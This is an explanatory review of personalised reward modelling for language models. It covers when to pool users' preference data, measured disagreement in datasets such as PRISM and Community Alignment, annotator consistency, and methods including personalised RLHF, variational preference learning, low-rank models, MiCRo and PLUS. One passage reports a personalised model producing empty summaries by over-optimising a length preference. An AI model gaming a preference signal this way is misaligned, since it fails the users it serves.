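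A user who contributes much more data than the others can also make the pooled estimate less accurate for them. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, σ² is 10 and τ² is 1. Two users with five readings each have an error of 2 if they work alone and 1.5 if they pool. When a third user joins with 25 readings, the first two users' error rises to 1.55, because the pooled average now leans towards the third user's tastes.

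Partial pooling at most halves the error of the better of full pooling and separate training, whatever σ² and τ² are. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a wider class of models in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. Federated learning trains a model across many devices without collecting their raw data in one place. Full pooling has the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor, if users differ by less than a certain threshold, and separate training does if they differ by more. A developer who doesn't know the threshold can train both ways and keep whichever model predicts held-out data better. The theorem assumes roughly equal amounts of data per user and a smooth, strongly convex loss, which most neural networks don't have. Because it holds only up to a constant factor, it also doesn't show the twofold gain that partial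 pooling can bring.

Real preference datasets have very different values of n. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two of them in experiments on personalised reward models. After preparation, PRISM had 1,287 users with about six conversations each, and the Reddit summary comparisons had 40 annotators with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. If the crossover were near 20, pooling would work better for PRISM and separate models would work better for the Reddit data.

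### What the sketch leaves out

People choose between responses, which gives less information than a numerical reading. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two responses differ by one unit of concision, a choice between them gives at most about as much information as a reading with variance 4. If τ² stays at 0.05, the crossover would move from 20 comparisons to 80.

Reward models also have to learn many numbers per user. In Donahue and Kleinberg's formula for linear regression with D qualities, the separate error is σ²D/(n − D − 1) when the qualities vary independently and each follows a bell curve. Suppose users disagree about only one of ten qualities. The pooled error stays at 0.05, but a separate model has to estimate all ten weights from one user's data, including the nine that everyone agrees on, so the crossover rises to just over 200 comparisons.

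A developer also has to estimate σ² and τ², and underestimating τ² pulls unusual users too far towards the average. The sketch treats each user's taste as fixed, but taste can vary by topic, so pooling one person's choices across topics raises the same problem.

Finally, the sketch pools Karl with everybody, when he might do better with people who share his tastes. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) groups users whose past comparisons suggest similar tastes. Its error bound has a noise term and a bias term, as the sketch does. Loosening the similarity threshold brings in more data but also admits people with different tastes. If a user's past comparisons provide little information about some qualities, one well-chosen new comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones, where d is the number of qualities.

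### Why some disagreement helps

Users can have more in common than an average preference. In Priya and Karl's example, responses had the same two measurable qualities for everyone, and only the weights were personal. A low-rank reward model has this structure, which reduces the number of parameters to learn, as Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) show in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. A real system isn't given the qualities of each response, so it has to learn them from users' choices, and disagreement between users helps it do this.

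*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when a system can efficiently learn the rewards of many users together. It models each user's reward for a response as a weighted sum of qualities shared across users, and the system learns both the qualities and each user's weights. Regret is the gap in reward, for the user being served, between the best response and the one the system ranks first. Learning is efficient if total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. According to Kang's theorem, this happens exactly when users' weights span every direction among the shared qualities that could change which response is best.

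When users are too alike, their choices may not show which qualities a response has. Suppose everyone gave concision and formality equal weight. Their choices would depend only on the sum of the two, so a concise, informal answer and a long-winded, formal one would get the same score from everybody, and no amount of data would tell them apart. That does no harm while everyone weighs the two equally. But if a few users care slightly more about formality, the best response for them depends on how much of the sum comes from each quality, and the only evidence about that is their slight preference. Priya and Karl make the qualities easy to separate because their weights, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), point in clearly different directions.

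If the condition fails, then by the theorem total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, so it never levels off. This lower bound applies to any learner whose choice of responses doesn't differ too much from the original language model's.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The set of users is finite, and the same users keep coming back.
- Each user's best response beats the second-best by at least a fixed margin, though the learner doesn't need to know its size.
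- The true reward function belongs to a closed and bounded set of candidates, and the learner finds the best-fitting candidate exactly.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two options.

The margin is hard to reconcile with language models because they can paraphrase almost any answer into another that is nearly as good. Kang defends it as a way to ignore differences too small for people to notice.

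The claim that diversity is necessary has a more serious problem. Kang's theorem about fixed datasets, which uses only the margin and the bounded set of candidates, shows that any candidate that recommends worse responses must also fit people's choices worse by at least some fixed amount γ. Another theorem in the paper proves that such a γ exists if and only if the user diversity condition holds. Together, the theorems imply that this condition always holds under the stated assumptions, so the logarithmic lower bound never applies.

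The upper bound on total regret grows at least in proportion to 1/γ², and γ can be tiny when users barely differ in a direction that matters. Learning described as efficient may then take far longer than any real user would wait.

Kang's simulations don't test this, because all their populations are diverse enough. In the online experiment, ten simulated users with ten shared qualities made 400,000 choices, or about 40,000 each, and total regret rose by less than 1% over the second half of each run. PRISM, by comparison, has six conversations per user.

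This result is compatible with the pooling sketch. A shared reward model is accurate for most users when they are alike, but the system then learns little about how the remaining users differ. Disagreement between users makes the shared model less accurate but provides the data needed to train a personalised one.

### A test with simulated students

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests how much earlier users' choices help with new users. Its benchmark, TutorDuel, contains only simulated users. A language model plays students described in short written profiles and chooses between tutors' answers.

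Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proof, worked examples or Socratic questioning. The student sees one answer in each of the two styles and chooses between them. The system starts with no preference data and never sees the students' profiles.

Regret measures how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's favourite. Some regret is unavoidable because the two styles must differ, so the researchers subtract it to get excess regret. A method's score is the percentage by which it reduces excess regret compared with random selection. Random selection scores 0, and a method that always showed the student's two favourite answers would score 100.

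The researchers' own method, CODuel, is a form of partial pooling. After each session, it fits a mixture of bell curves to the preferences of all the students so far. This mixture serves as the prior, or starting estimate, for the next student, and each choice that student makes updates the estimate. The mixture always includes one broad component in case the next student is unlike any earlier one. A gate switches the learned prior on only while it predicts past students' choices better than learning about each student from scratch.

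Puech and colleagues ran the methods on three groups of 350 new students with new topics. The first group used eight hand-written profiles. The second combined traits such as preferred length and tone, and the third added quirks such as a dislike of numbered lists.

| Method | Hand-written profiles | Combined traits | Traits plus quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model for everyone | 17 | 31 | 33 |
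| Each student learned separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| HierTS, a method that learns the population average | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Per-user oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel removed 44–48% of the excess regret, more than any other method the researchers tried. The first two rows also show the crossover from the sketch. Separate learning beat the pooled model in the first group but lost to it in the other two. Every student made 24 choices, so n was the same throughout, but students differed more in the first group. Differences between students accounted for 50% of the variation in preferences there, compared with 30% and 35% in the other two.

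HierTS did worse than separate learning in the first group, which Puech and colleagues attribute to it pulling students towards an average that suited them badly. Consistent with that explanation, replacing CODuel's mixture with a single narrow type in their ablations raised excess regret by 9% to 30% on the three groups. On the students used for development, a single bell curve with a learned spread did as well as the full mixture. Estimating how widely users vary (τ² in the sketch) seems to have mattered more than sorting them into types.

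CODuel achieved 54–57% of the score of the per-user oracle, which uses the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the oracle has a student's weights from the first question and CODuel has to learn them. CODuel's advantage over separate learning grew as students accumulated, with excess regret 14–16% lower in the first quarter of arrivals and 27–31% lower in the last.

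As a control, the researchers ran a numerical simulation in which users' preferences had no shared structure. The other methods that share data between users had 48% to 207% more excess regret than separate learning. CODuel had 13% more without its gate and stayed within 1% of separate learning with it. In a second control, they shuffled the style labels separately for each simulated student. CODuel again stayed within 1% of separate learning, but it did about as well without the gate.

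Two of the researchers checked the simulated choices by judging 204 comparisons themselves. One agreed with the language model 74% of the time and the other 73%, and they agreed with each other 70% of the time. This suggests that the model simulates the profiles plausibly, but it isn't evidence that real students differ as the profiles do. The size of the benefit also depends on which model simulates the students. With a different model, CODuel still ranked first but scored 53 to 59 instead of 44 to 48.

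## How far people's preferences differ: surveys and annotation data

To decide how far to pool real users' data, a developer has to measure how much their tastes vary (τ² in the pooling sketch), separately from the noise in their choices. Surveys and annotation data show plenty of disagreement, but they reveal much less about what share of it reflects taste.

### A survey in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of them at Meta, prepared 60 everyday chatbot prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt came with four answers. Two were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default output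 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite answer to each.

Seventy percent of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Choosing an answer at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the opposite end 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average over prompts, excluding those where they chose the Llama answer.

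In every country, people's scores centred on the middle of the scales, with a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, all 21 models' answers fell almost entirely in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. This tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

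To compare people with models, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and found that 41% of participants scored at or above both minimums. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than every model tested, on at least one dimension. This doesn't mean that they would reject 59% of the models' answers, since someone with traditional values may be happy with a packing list from a model that scores as more secular.

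Some of the spread between people is also due to chance. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts divided evenly. People with no leanings who picked at random among the three prepared answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 15,000 of them would also fall in all four quadrants. The finding about the models is firmer, because the researchers ran each model 20 times and nearly all the results fell in one corner.

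### Why sampled answers hide disagreement

Developers usually generate the responses that people compare by sampling repeatedly from one model or a few. The samples differ much less in values than in wording. On average across the models, a set of four responses contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If the four draws are independent, any one answer is traditional about 4% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably make the values more varied.

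A reward model trained on such samples misses some differences between users. If two responses are equally formal, how much a user cares about formality can't affect the choice between them, so Priya and Karl could keep making identical choices even though they disagree about it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but choices between two secular replies don't show which kind a user wants.

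Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The simple prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" is enough to do this. The model writes all four responses together, so the earlier ones are in its context when it writes the later ones. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt names neither.

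To test whether this helps training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and compared three sources of candidate answers: repeated samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama. GPT-4o picked the answer that better fitted a target value, and the researchers fine-tuned models on those picks. Models trained on either of the first two sources, both sampled independently, beat the original model only about half the time, while those trained on negatively correlated samples won around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these final comparisons, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers and involves no human disagreement.

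A dataset built this way is better for learning what people disagree about but worse for estimating how often they disagree, because answers written to represent diverse values will probably divide users more often than a chatbot's usual answers do.

### Community Alignment and PRISM

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default Llama answer. The table compares the dataset with PRISM.

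| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons. Such explanations could reveal when two annotators have only understood "helpful" differently.

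Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 from English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States matched to census data on age, sex and ethnicity. The whole group still skews white, Western and educated. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn.

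In PRISM, no single model satisfied most people. The model Americans chose most often would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. Inconsistent judgement must be part of the reason the figure isn't higher, but PRISM is poorly suited to measuring how much it contributes.

One reason is that each person provides little data. With the pooling sketch's numbers, 19 comparisons would give a user's own data a weight of 0.49 if each comparison were as informative as a numerical reading, and about 0.19 at the more realistic crossover of 80 comparisons. Even 0.19 is too high, because after the first turn both answers come from the same model and tend to be alike.

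A bigger obstacle is that participants wrote their own prompts, so people rarely judged the same pair of answers. With only one judge per pair, it is impossible to count the pairs on which people disagree. It is also hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues give the hypothetical example that if men asked more about aliens, and GPT-4 answered those questions badly, men would appear to dislike GPT-4. They did find groups of participants who had asked the same thing, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Their ratings still differed, though such groups are small.

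Self-chosen prompts can also make a shared model look better than it is. In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up with the same participants, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on pooled data can learn preferences that go with particular kinds of prompt. If people who ask about scripture tend to like one style and people who ask about tax law another, a model can serve both groups without being told who is asking. Good results for a shared model on PRISM are therefore weak evidence that people agree.

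### Counting contested pairs

Measuring disagreement directly requires several people to judge the same pair of responses. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call a pair controversial, or contested, if users disagree at all, and highly contested if at least 30% of users go against the majority. They also compute how often each user sides with the majority. They apply these measures to three datasets.

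| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Only the Reddit summaries use human judgements, which come from the five annotators who labelled the most. The simulated users in P-SOUPS disagree on nearly all pairs by design, because they were given opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. One of them disagrees with the majority on 67% of all pairs. Since 87% of pairs are contested, this one model is in the minority on about three-quarters of the contested pairs.

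Half of the Reddit pairs are contested even though every annotator agrees with the majority more than 80% of the time, because one dissenter out of five is enough to make a pair contested. If all five annotators judged every pair, 51% of pairs were unanimous, 22% split four to one and 27% split three to two. Average agreement with the majority is then 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6, or 85%.

The contested share also depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose everyone has the same taste but picks the worse summary 16% of the time. Two annotators would disagree on 27% of pairs, five on 58% and eight on 75%. Comparing Dong and colleagues' 49% with a figure from a panel of a different size therefore means little.

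Members of this careless panel of five would also agree with the majority about 85% of the time, like those of the real panel, but they would split three to two on only 18% of pairs, compared with 27% in the data. The real disagreement is more concentrated on certain pairs. People's tastes may differ on those pairs, or the two summaries may be so similar in quality that anyone would hesitate.

Other human datasets show disagreement on a similar scale. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They set aside pairs on which annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator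 who strongly preferred it, which is harder to attribute to hesitation. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it saw less conflict than the annotators expressed.

### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between how accurately a shared model predicts individual users' choices and the highest accuracy that any model could reach. People's own consistency sets that ceiling, because even a personalised reward model can't reliably predict a choice that the user would make differently tomorrow.

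For the Reddit summaries, a shared model that always sided with the majority would be right 85% of the time. That figure is slightly too high, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. Predicting each annotator's choice from the other four, and guessing at random when they tie, would be right about 77% of the time. A good shared model should fall between the two. Dong and colleagues suggest, by analogy with survey research, that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If the ceiling were 90%, there would be room to improve on a shared model by 5 to 13 points.

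The five Reddit annotators may not differ in taste at all. The same split of votes implies that two different annotators agree on about 75% of pairs. If an annotator who saw the same pairs again also repeated 75% of her choices, all the disagreement between annotators could be noise. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements to settle this, and their table has a question mark for the annotators' consistency. It gives a perfect 1 for the two synthetic datasets, because simulated users always make the same choice on the same pair.

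A shared reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as a ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts comparing research reports agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, and treats this as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. But three experts judged each pair and were unanimous on 57.8% of them, so a shared model that always matched the majority would agree with the individual experts 86% of the time. A personalised model could do better if the experts differ consistently.

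### Judging the same pair twice

There are very few figures on how often people make the same choice when shown the same two model responses again, and the most direct one comes from ten people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

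With so few comparisons, the 95% margin of error is at least 10 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may reflect hesitation rather than reversed preferences.

With a repeat rate of 68%, the best possible accuracy is somewhere between 68% and 80%. Suppose someone picks their favourite of two responses with probability p each time. Two independent judgements match with probability p² + (1 − p)², but a model that knows the favourite predicts each one correctly with probability p. If p is 0.8 for every pair, the judgements match 68% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%. If the person is instead certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random for the rest, the judgements still match 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%. For the strong preferences, the best possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%.

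The other evidence is less direct. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. However, PRISM participants rated answers side by side, so a reply may have scored worse because the answers shown with it were better. For images, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that a single annotator re-rated some images after six months, with moderate agreement between the two sets of ratings.

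People's general statements about what they want seem steadier than their individual judgements. When 530 PRISM participants returned after two years, 92% told Kirk, Liu and colleagues that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. When they ranked four models and rated each one in the same session, the top-ranked model got the top rating in only 69% of trials. The 69% figure measures agreement between two ways of asking, so it doesn't show whether preferences last.

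Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold a choice just after making it. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then had to justify their pick. On 200 occasions, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the swapped response as specific and accurate, although it had factual errors that the original choice did not. The result suggests that many single choices are weakly held. It doesn't show how often people would change their choice if asked again, because someone who misses a swap might still choose the same way.

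Inconsistent judgements may not cancel out when pooled. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

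## How a reward model is fitted to an individual user

To the extent that disagreement in these datasets reflects taste, a reward model needs information about the user to account for it. Some methods give each user separate parameters, some represent the user as a list of numbers, and others have the reward model read text about the user. The choice affects how much a company has to store, how much a new user has to do before the scores fit them, and which tastes the model can express.

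### A separate model for each user

The most direct method uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a function r_u(x,y) to user u's choices alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, consider this infeasible in many cases, because a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons and a company would have to train and maintain one for every user. As Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) note in *PAL*, a model fitted to one user also doesn't generalise to other people, so each new user needs a model trained from scratch.

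Developers can reduce the storage needed for each user by freezing a large network and training only a small set of added weights per user. This does less to address the shortage of data. *One Adapts to Any* argues that even these weights overfit when trained from scratch, meaning that they fit chance patterns in a user's few recorded choices and predict new choices badly.

### A vector for each user

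Personalised RLHF, the method in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, keeps one network and learns an embedding for each user, which is a block of numbers with a shared part and a personal offset:

e_u = e₀ + o_u

The language model receives the embedding before the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. The method is a form of direct preference optimisation, so a response's score for user u is implicit and depends on how much more likely the personalised model is to write the response than the original model.

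Each comparison enters the training loss twice:

loss = α × (loss using e_u) + (1 − α) × (loss using e₀)

The second, user-agnostic term fits e₀ to everyone's pooled choices, so that the model has a sensible default for new users. Without this term, e₀ would appear in training only with a user's offset added. New users can also describe themselves in writing, and the language model takes the description as input alongside e₀. The method's main weakness is that new users can't get an offset until they have made some choices and the developer has trained the system on those choices.

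One test of personalised RLHF used ten annotators from the Reddit summary data but replaced their real choices with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For those three, the trained model wrote nothing, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The researchers had predicted this and counted it as a success, because under the Bradley–Terry model a perfectly consistent preference for shorter text implies an unlimited gap in scores. But a real reader who keeps choosing the shorter summary presumably still wants a summary. Comparisons show only what a user prefers among the responses offered, so any method that optimises hard for that preference can take it further than the user wants.

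Variational preference learning computes the user's vector instead of looking it up. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that takes in a few of a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z. The reward model then takes z as an input:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x,A,z) − r(x,B,z))

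The encoder and the reward model are trained together. Their training objective favours accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalises the encoder for moving its distribution away from a fixed starting distribution, the prior. When a new user labels a few comparisons, the encoder produces a distribution for that user without further training. A wide distribution means the user's preferences are still uncertain, and the system can choose its next question to reduce that uncertainty.

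The penalty also creates the method's main weakness. An encoder that ignores the user's choices and always outputs the prior incurs no penalty. If the reward model can fit most of the training choices without z, training may settle on that solution, which statisticians call posterior collapse. The developer then has a shared reward model that looks personalised. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the collapse happens in variational preference learning when data are sparse and the reward network is very flexible. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, saw a related symptom when they ran variational preference learning on their own benchmarks: the users' vectors barely changed as the users supplied more examples.

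### A few weights on shared scores

A low-rank reward model, which has the same structure as the Priya and Karl example, stores much less about each user:

r_u(x,y) = λ_u · φ(x,y)

Here φ(x,y) is the list of shared scores, such as concision and formality, and λ_u is the user's list of weights, such as Priya's (2, 0.5) or Karl's (0.5, 2). The methods LoRe and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) fit φ and all users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then freeze φ and fit only a set of weights for each new user.

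The learned dimensions needn't correspond to qualities people would name. If the network learned the sum and difference of concision and formality instead of the two qualities themselves, Priya's weights would become (1.25, 0.75) and Karl's (1.25, −0.75), but every prediction would stay the same. Because so many solutions fit equally well, joint training can be unstable. PReF first factorises the table of users' choices to get rough initial estimates of φ and the weights, then penalises large weights during training.

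LoRe is a simpler method, in which Bose and colleagues freeze an existing reward model and train one linear layer on top to produce the shared scores. They require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Priya's weights would be (0.8, 0.2) and Karl's (0.2, 0.8), with the shared scores 2.5 times as large to compensate. A user who disliked formality couldn't have a negative weight on it, so the network would need another score that favours informal text.

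Once φ is fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best solution. After each answer, PReF chooses the next question by looking for the pair of responses between which the user's choice is hardest to predict, given the weights they might still have. If Priya's answers have shown how much she values concision but not how much she values formality, the next two responses should be equally concise and differ in formality. PReF generates such a pair by steering a language model in opposite directions along the uncertain dimension. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to find a user's weights.

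Collecting more answers from a user doesn't help if they care about something φ doesn't measure. If almost nobody in the training data cared about humour, training did not push the network to learn a score for it, and without that score Karl can't be given a weight for humour.

#### Prototypes and mixtures

PAL starts from a different idea of taste, the ideal point model of the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Each user has an ideal response in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues build each user's ideal point a_u from K learned prototypes:

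a_u = w_u1 p₁ + … + w_uK p_K

score = −‖f(x,y) − f(a_u)‖²

The network f maps responses and ideal points into a space where distance reflects people's judgements, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose a reader likes answers of about 200 words, and so chooses a 150-word answer over a 400-word one and over a 20-word one. A single weight on length can't explain both choices, because the first favours the shorter answer and the second the longer. A low-rank reward model could explain them only if it had learned a score that peaks at medium lengths.

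In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the score measures how closely the response's direction in the learned space matches that of the ideal point. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is itself a low-rank reward model. In both versions, a new user supplies a few choices to fit the K weights, and can start from the average of existing users before making any. Because a mixture of prototypes always lies between them, the model can only approximate a user whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype.

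PAL and LoRe give a user the same weights for every prompt. MiCRo, by Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, lets the weights vary. It has K reward heads, which are separate scoring functions on a common network, and a small network called a router that sets their weights from the prompt x and a stated context c:

P(A chosen over B) = Σ_k w_k(x,c) σ(r_k(x,A) − r_k(x,B))

This formula averages the heads' probabilities, whereas a low-rank reward model averages scores. Suppose two heads have equal weight, and one scores A 6 points above B while the other scores B 1 point above A. Averaging the scores gives A a lead of 2.5 points, which implies people choose A 92% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives 63%, because it limits how far one head's extreme score can move the result.

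Shen and colleagues train the heads on comparisons with no record of who made them, and at this stage the router sees only the prompt. They then tune the router on a small number of examples that come with context, such as a user's instructions or demographic details. For each example, they multiply every head's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where τ controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. For example, if two heads start with equal weights, and one gives the user's choice a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2, then with τ = 1 their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The router learns to predict these adjusted weights from the context, so it can also weight the heads for contexts it hasn't seen.

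MiCRo stores no numbers for individual users, so a new user only has to supply context. However, two people with the same instructions and prompt get the same ranking. The heads also may not correspond to kinds of people. In two of the training datasets, Shen and colleagues created the disagreement by mixing judgements made on different criteria, and the method has no record of who made each choice, so it cannot link one person's choices.

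#### A better starting point

When a user has made only one or two choices, the fitted weights depend heavily on where the fitting starts. PReF's penalty on large weights pulls a new user towards zero on every dimension, which means indifference. After a single choice, the direction of the weights depends entirely on that choice. An alternative, from the pooling sketch, is to pull the user towards the average person.

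Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns the starting point. It uses the low-rank formula but begins every user at the same weights w₀ and moves them by one step, or a few, in the direction that best explains their choices:

w_u = w₀ − α∇L_u(w₀)

L_u is the prediction loss on user u's choices, ∇ its gradient and α the step size. Training simulates fitting the model to new users. For each training user, the system takes a gradient step based on 10% of their choices and measures its errors on the other 90%. It then adjusts the starting weights w₀ and the shared scores so that the same step would have led to fewer errors. The result resembles partial pooling, since w₀ is learned from all training users and the small step limits how far one person's few choices can move the weights.

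The experiments used one step and only two shared scores, and adding more scores made little difference. The main weakness is that such a short step may leave an unusual user's reward model too close to everyone else's. To counter this, the method gives more weight in training to users whose choices remain hard to predict. But choices can be hard to predict because of rare tastes or careless clicking, and the method treats both alike.

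### Text about the user

Embeddings and weights are hard for people to interpret. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, which replaces them with a short written summary of the user. A language model, the summariser, generates this summary, z, from the user's past conversations. The reward model then takes z as an additional input and scores a response y to a prompt x as r(x,y|z).

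Nam and colleagues train the two models in alternation. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries. The summariser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a summary is

log σ(r(x, chosen|z) − r(x, rejected|z))

The summariser therefore receives a higher reward when its summary helps the reward model score the chosen response clearly above the rejected one. In a test with simulated users who liked talking about either cats or dogs, an untrained summariser wrote that a user seemed to appreciate affectionate, playful pets, which did not distinguish the two groups. The trained summariser wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats and not about dogs. Training the summariser and reward model together also mattered more than the summariser's size, as GPT-4o's summaries were less useful than those of a small model trained this way.

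A new user only needs to supply past conversations, with or without labelled choices, and could in principle read and correct the summary. However, the summariser is rewarded for improving predictions, which a summary can do even if the user wouldn't agree with it. The main technical weakness is that the two models are trained jointly, so each keeps changing while the other learns from it. Nam and colleagues warn that the results may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The reward model also predicted poorly for PRISM participants who weren't in the training data.

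#### Past choices in the prompt

An even easier method is to skip the summary and paste the user's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt, with the responses labelled "chosen" and "rejected". The model infers the user's preferences from these examples, so the developer doesn't need to train anything for each user and stores only their history.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* tested whether reward models trained this way use the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history. The researchers swapped the labels, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but they had apparently learned to rely on other clues in it, such as the topics a user had asked about.

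A result from Nam and colleagues fits this explanation. A reward model with the user's past choices in its prompt made no errors on users who, like those in training, preferred cats or dogs. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% for new users whose choices were between birds and rabbits.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes test-time training as a remedy. Before scoring anything for a user, the system writes each past comparison into part of the network's weights, W:

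W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The vector v is a learned direction associated with high scores, and η sets the size of the update. Roughly speaking, after the update, a new response scores higher the more it resembles the responses the user chose and lower the more it resembles those they rejected.

Suppose each response is represented by two numbers, its concision and its formality. Priya chose A, at (1, 0), over B, at (0, 1), so k⁺ − k⁻ is (1, −1). A new response at (0.8, 0.3) then gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 units. Swapping her labels would make it lose 0.5 units instead. The paper proves this exact reversal for a simplified network with one adapted block. In full networks, swapping the labels changed 78% of the predictions, compared with 14% when the history was in the prompt.

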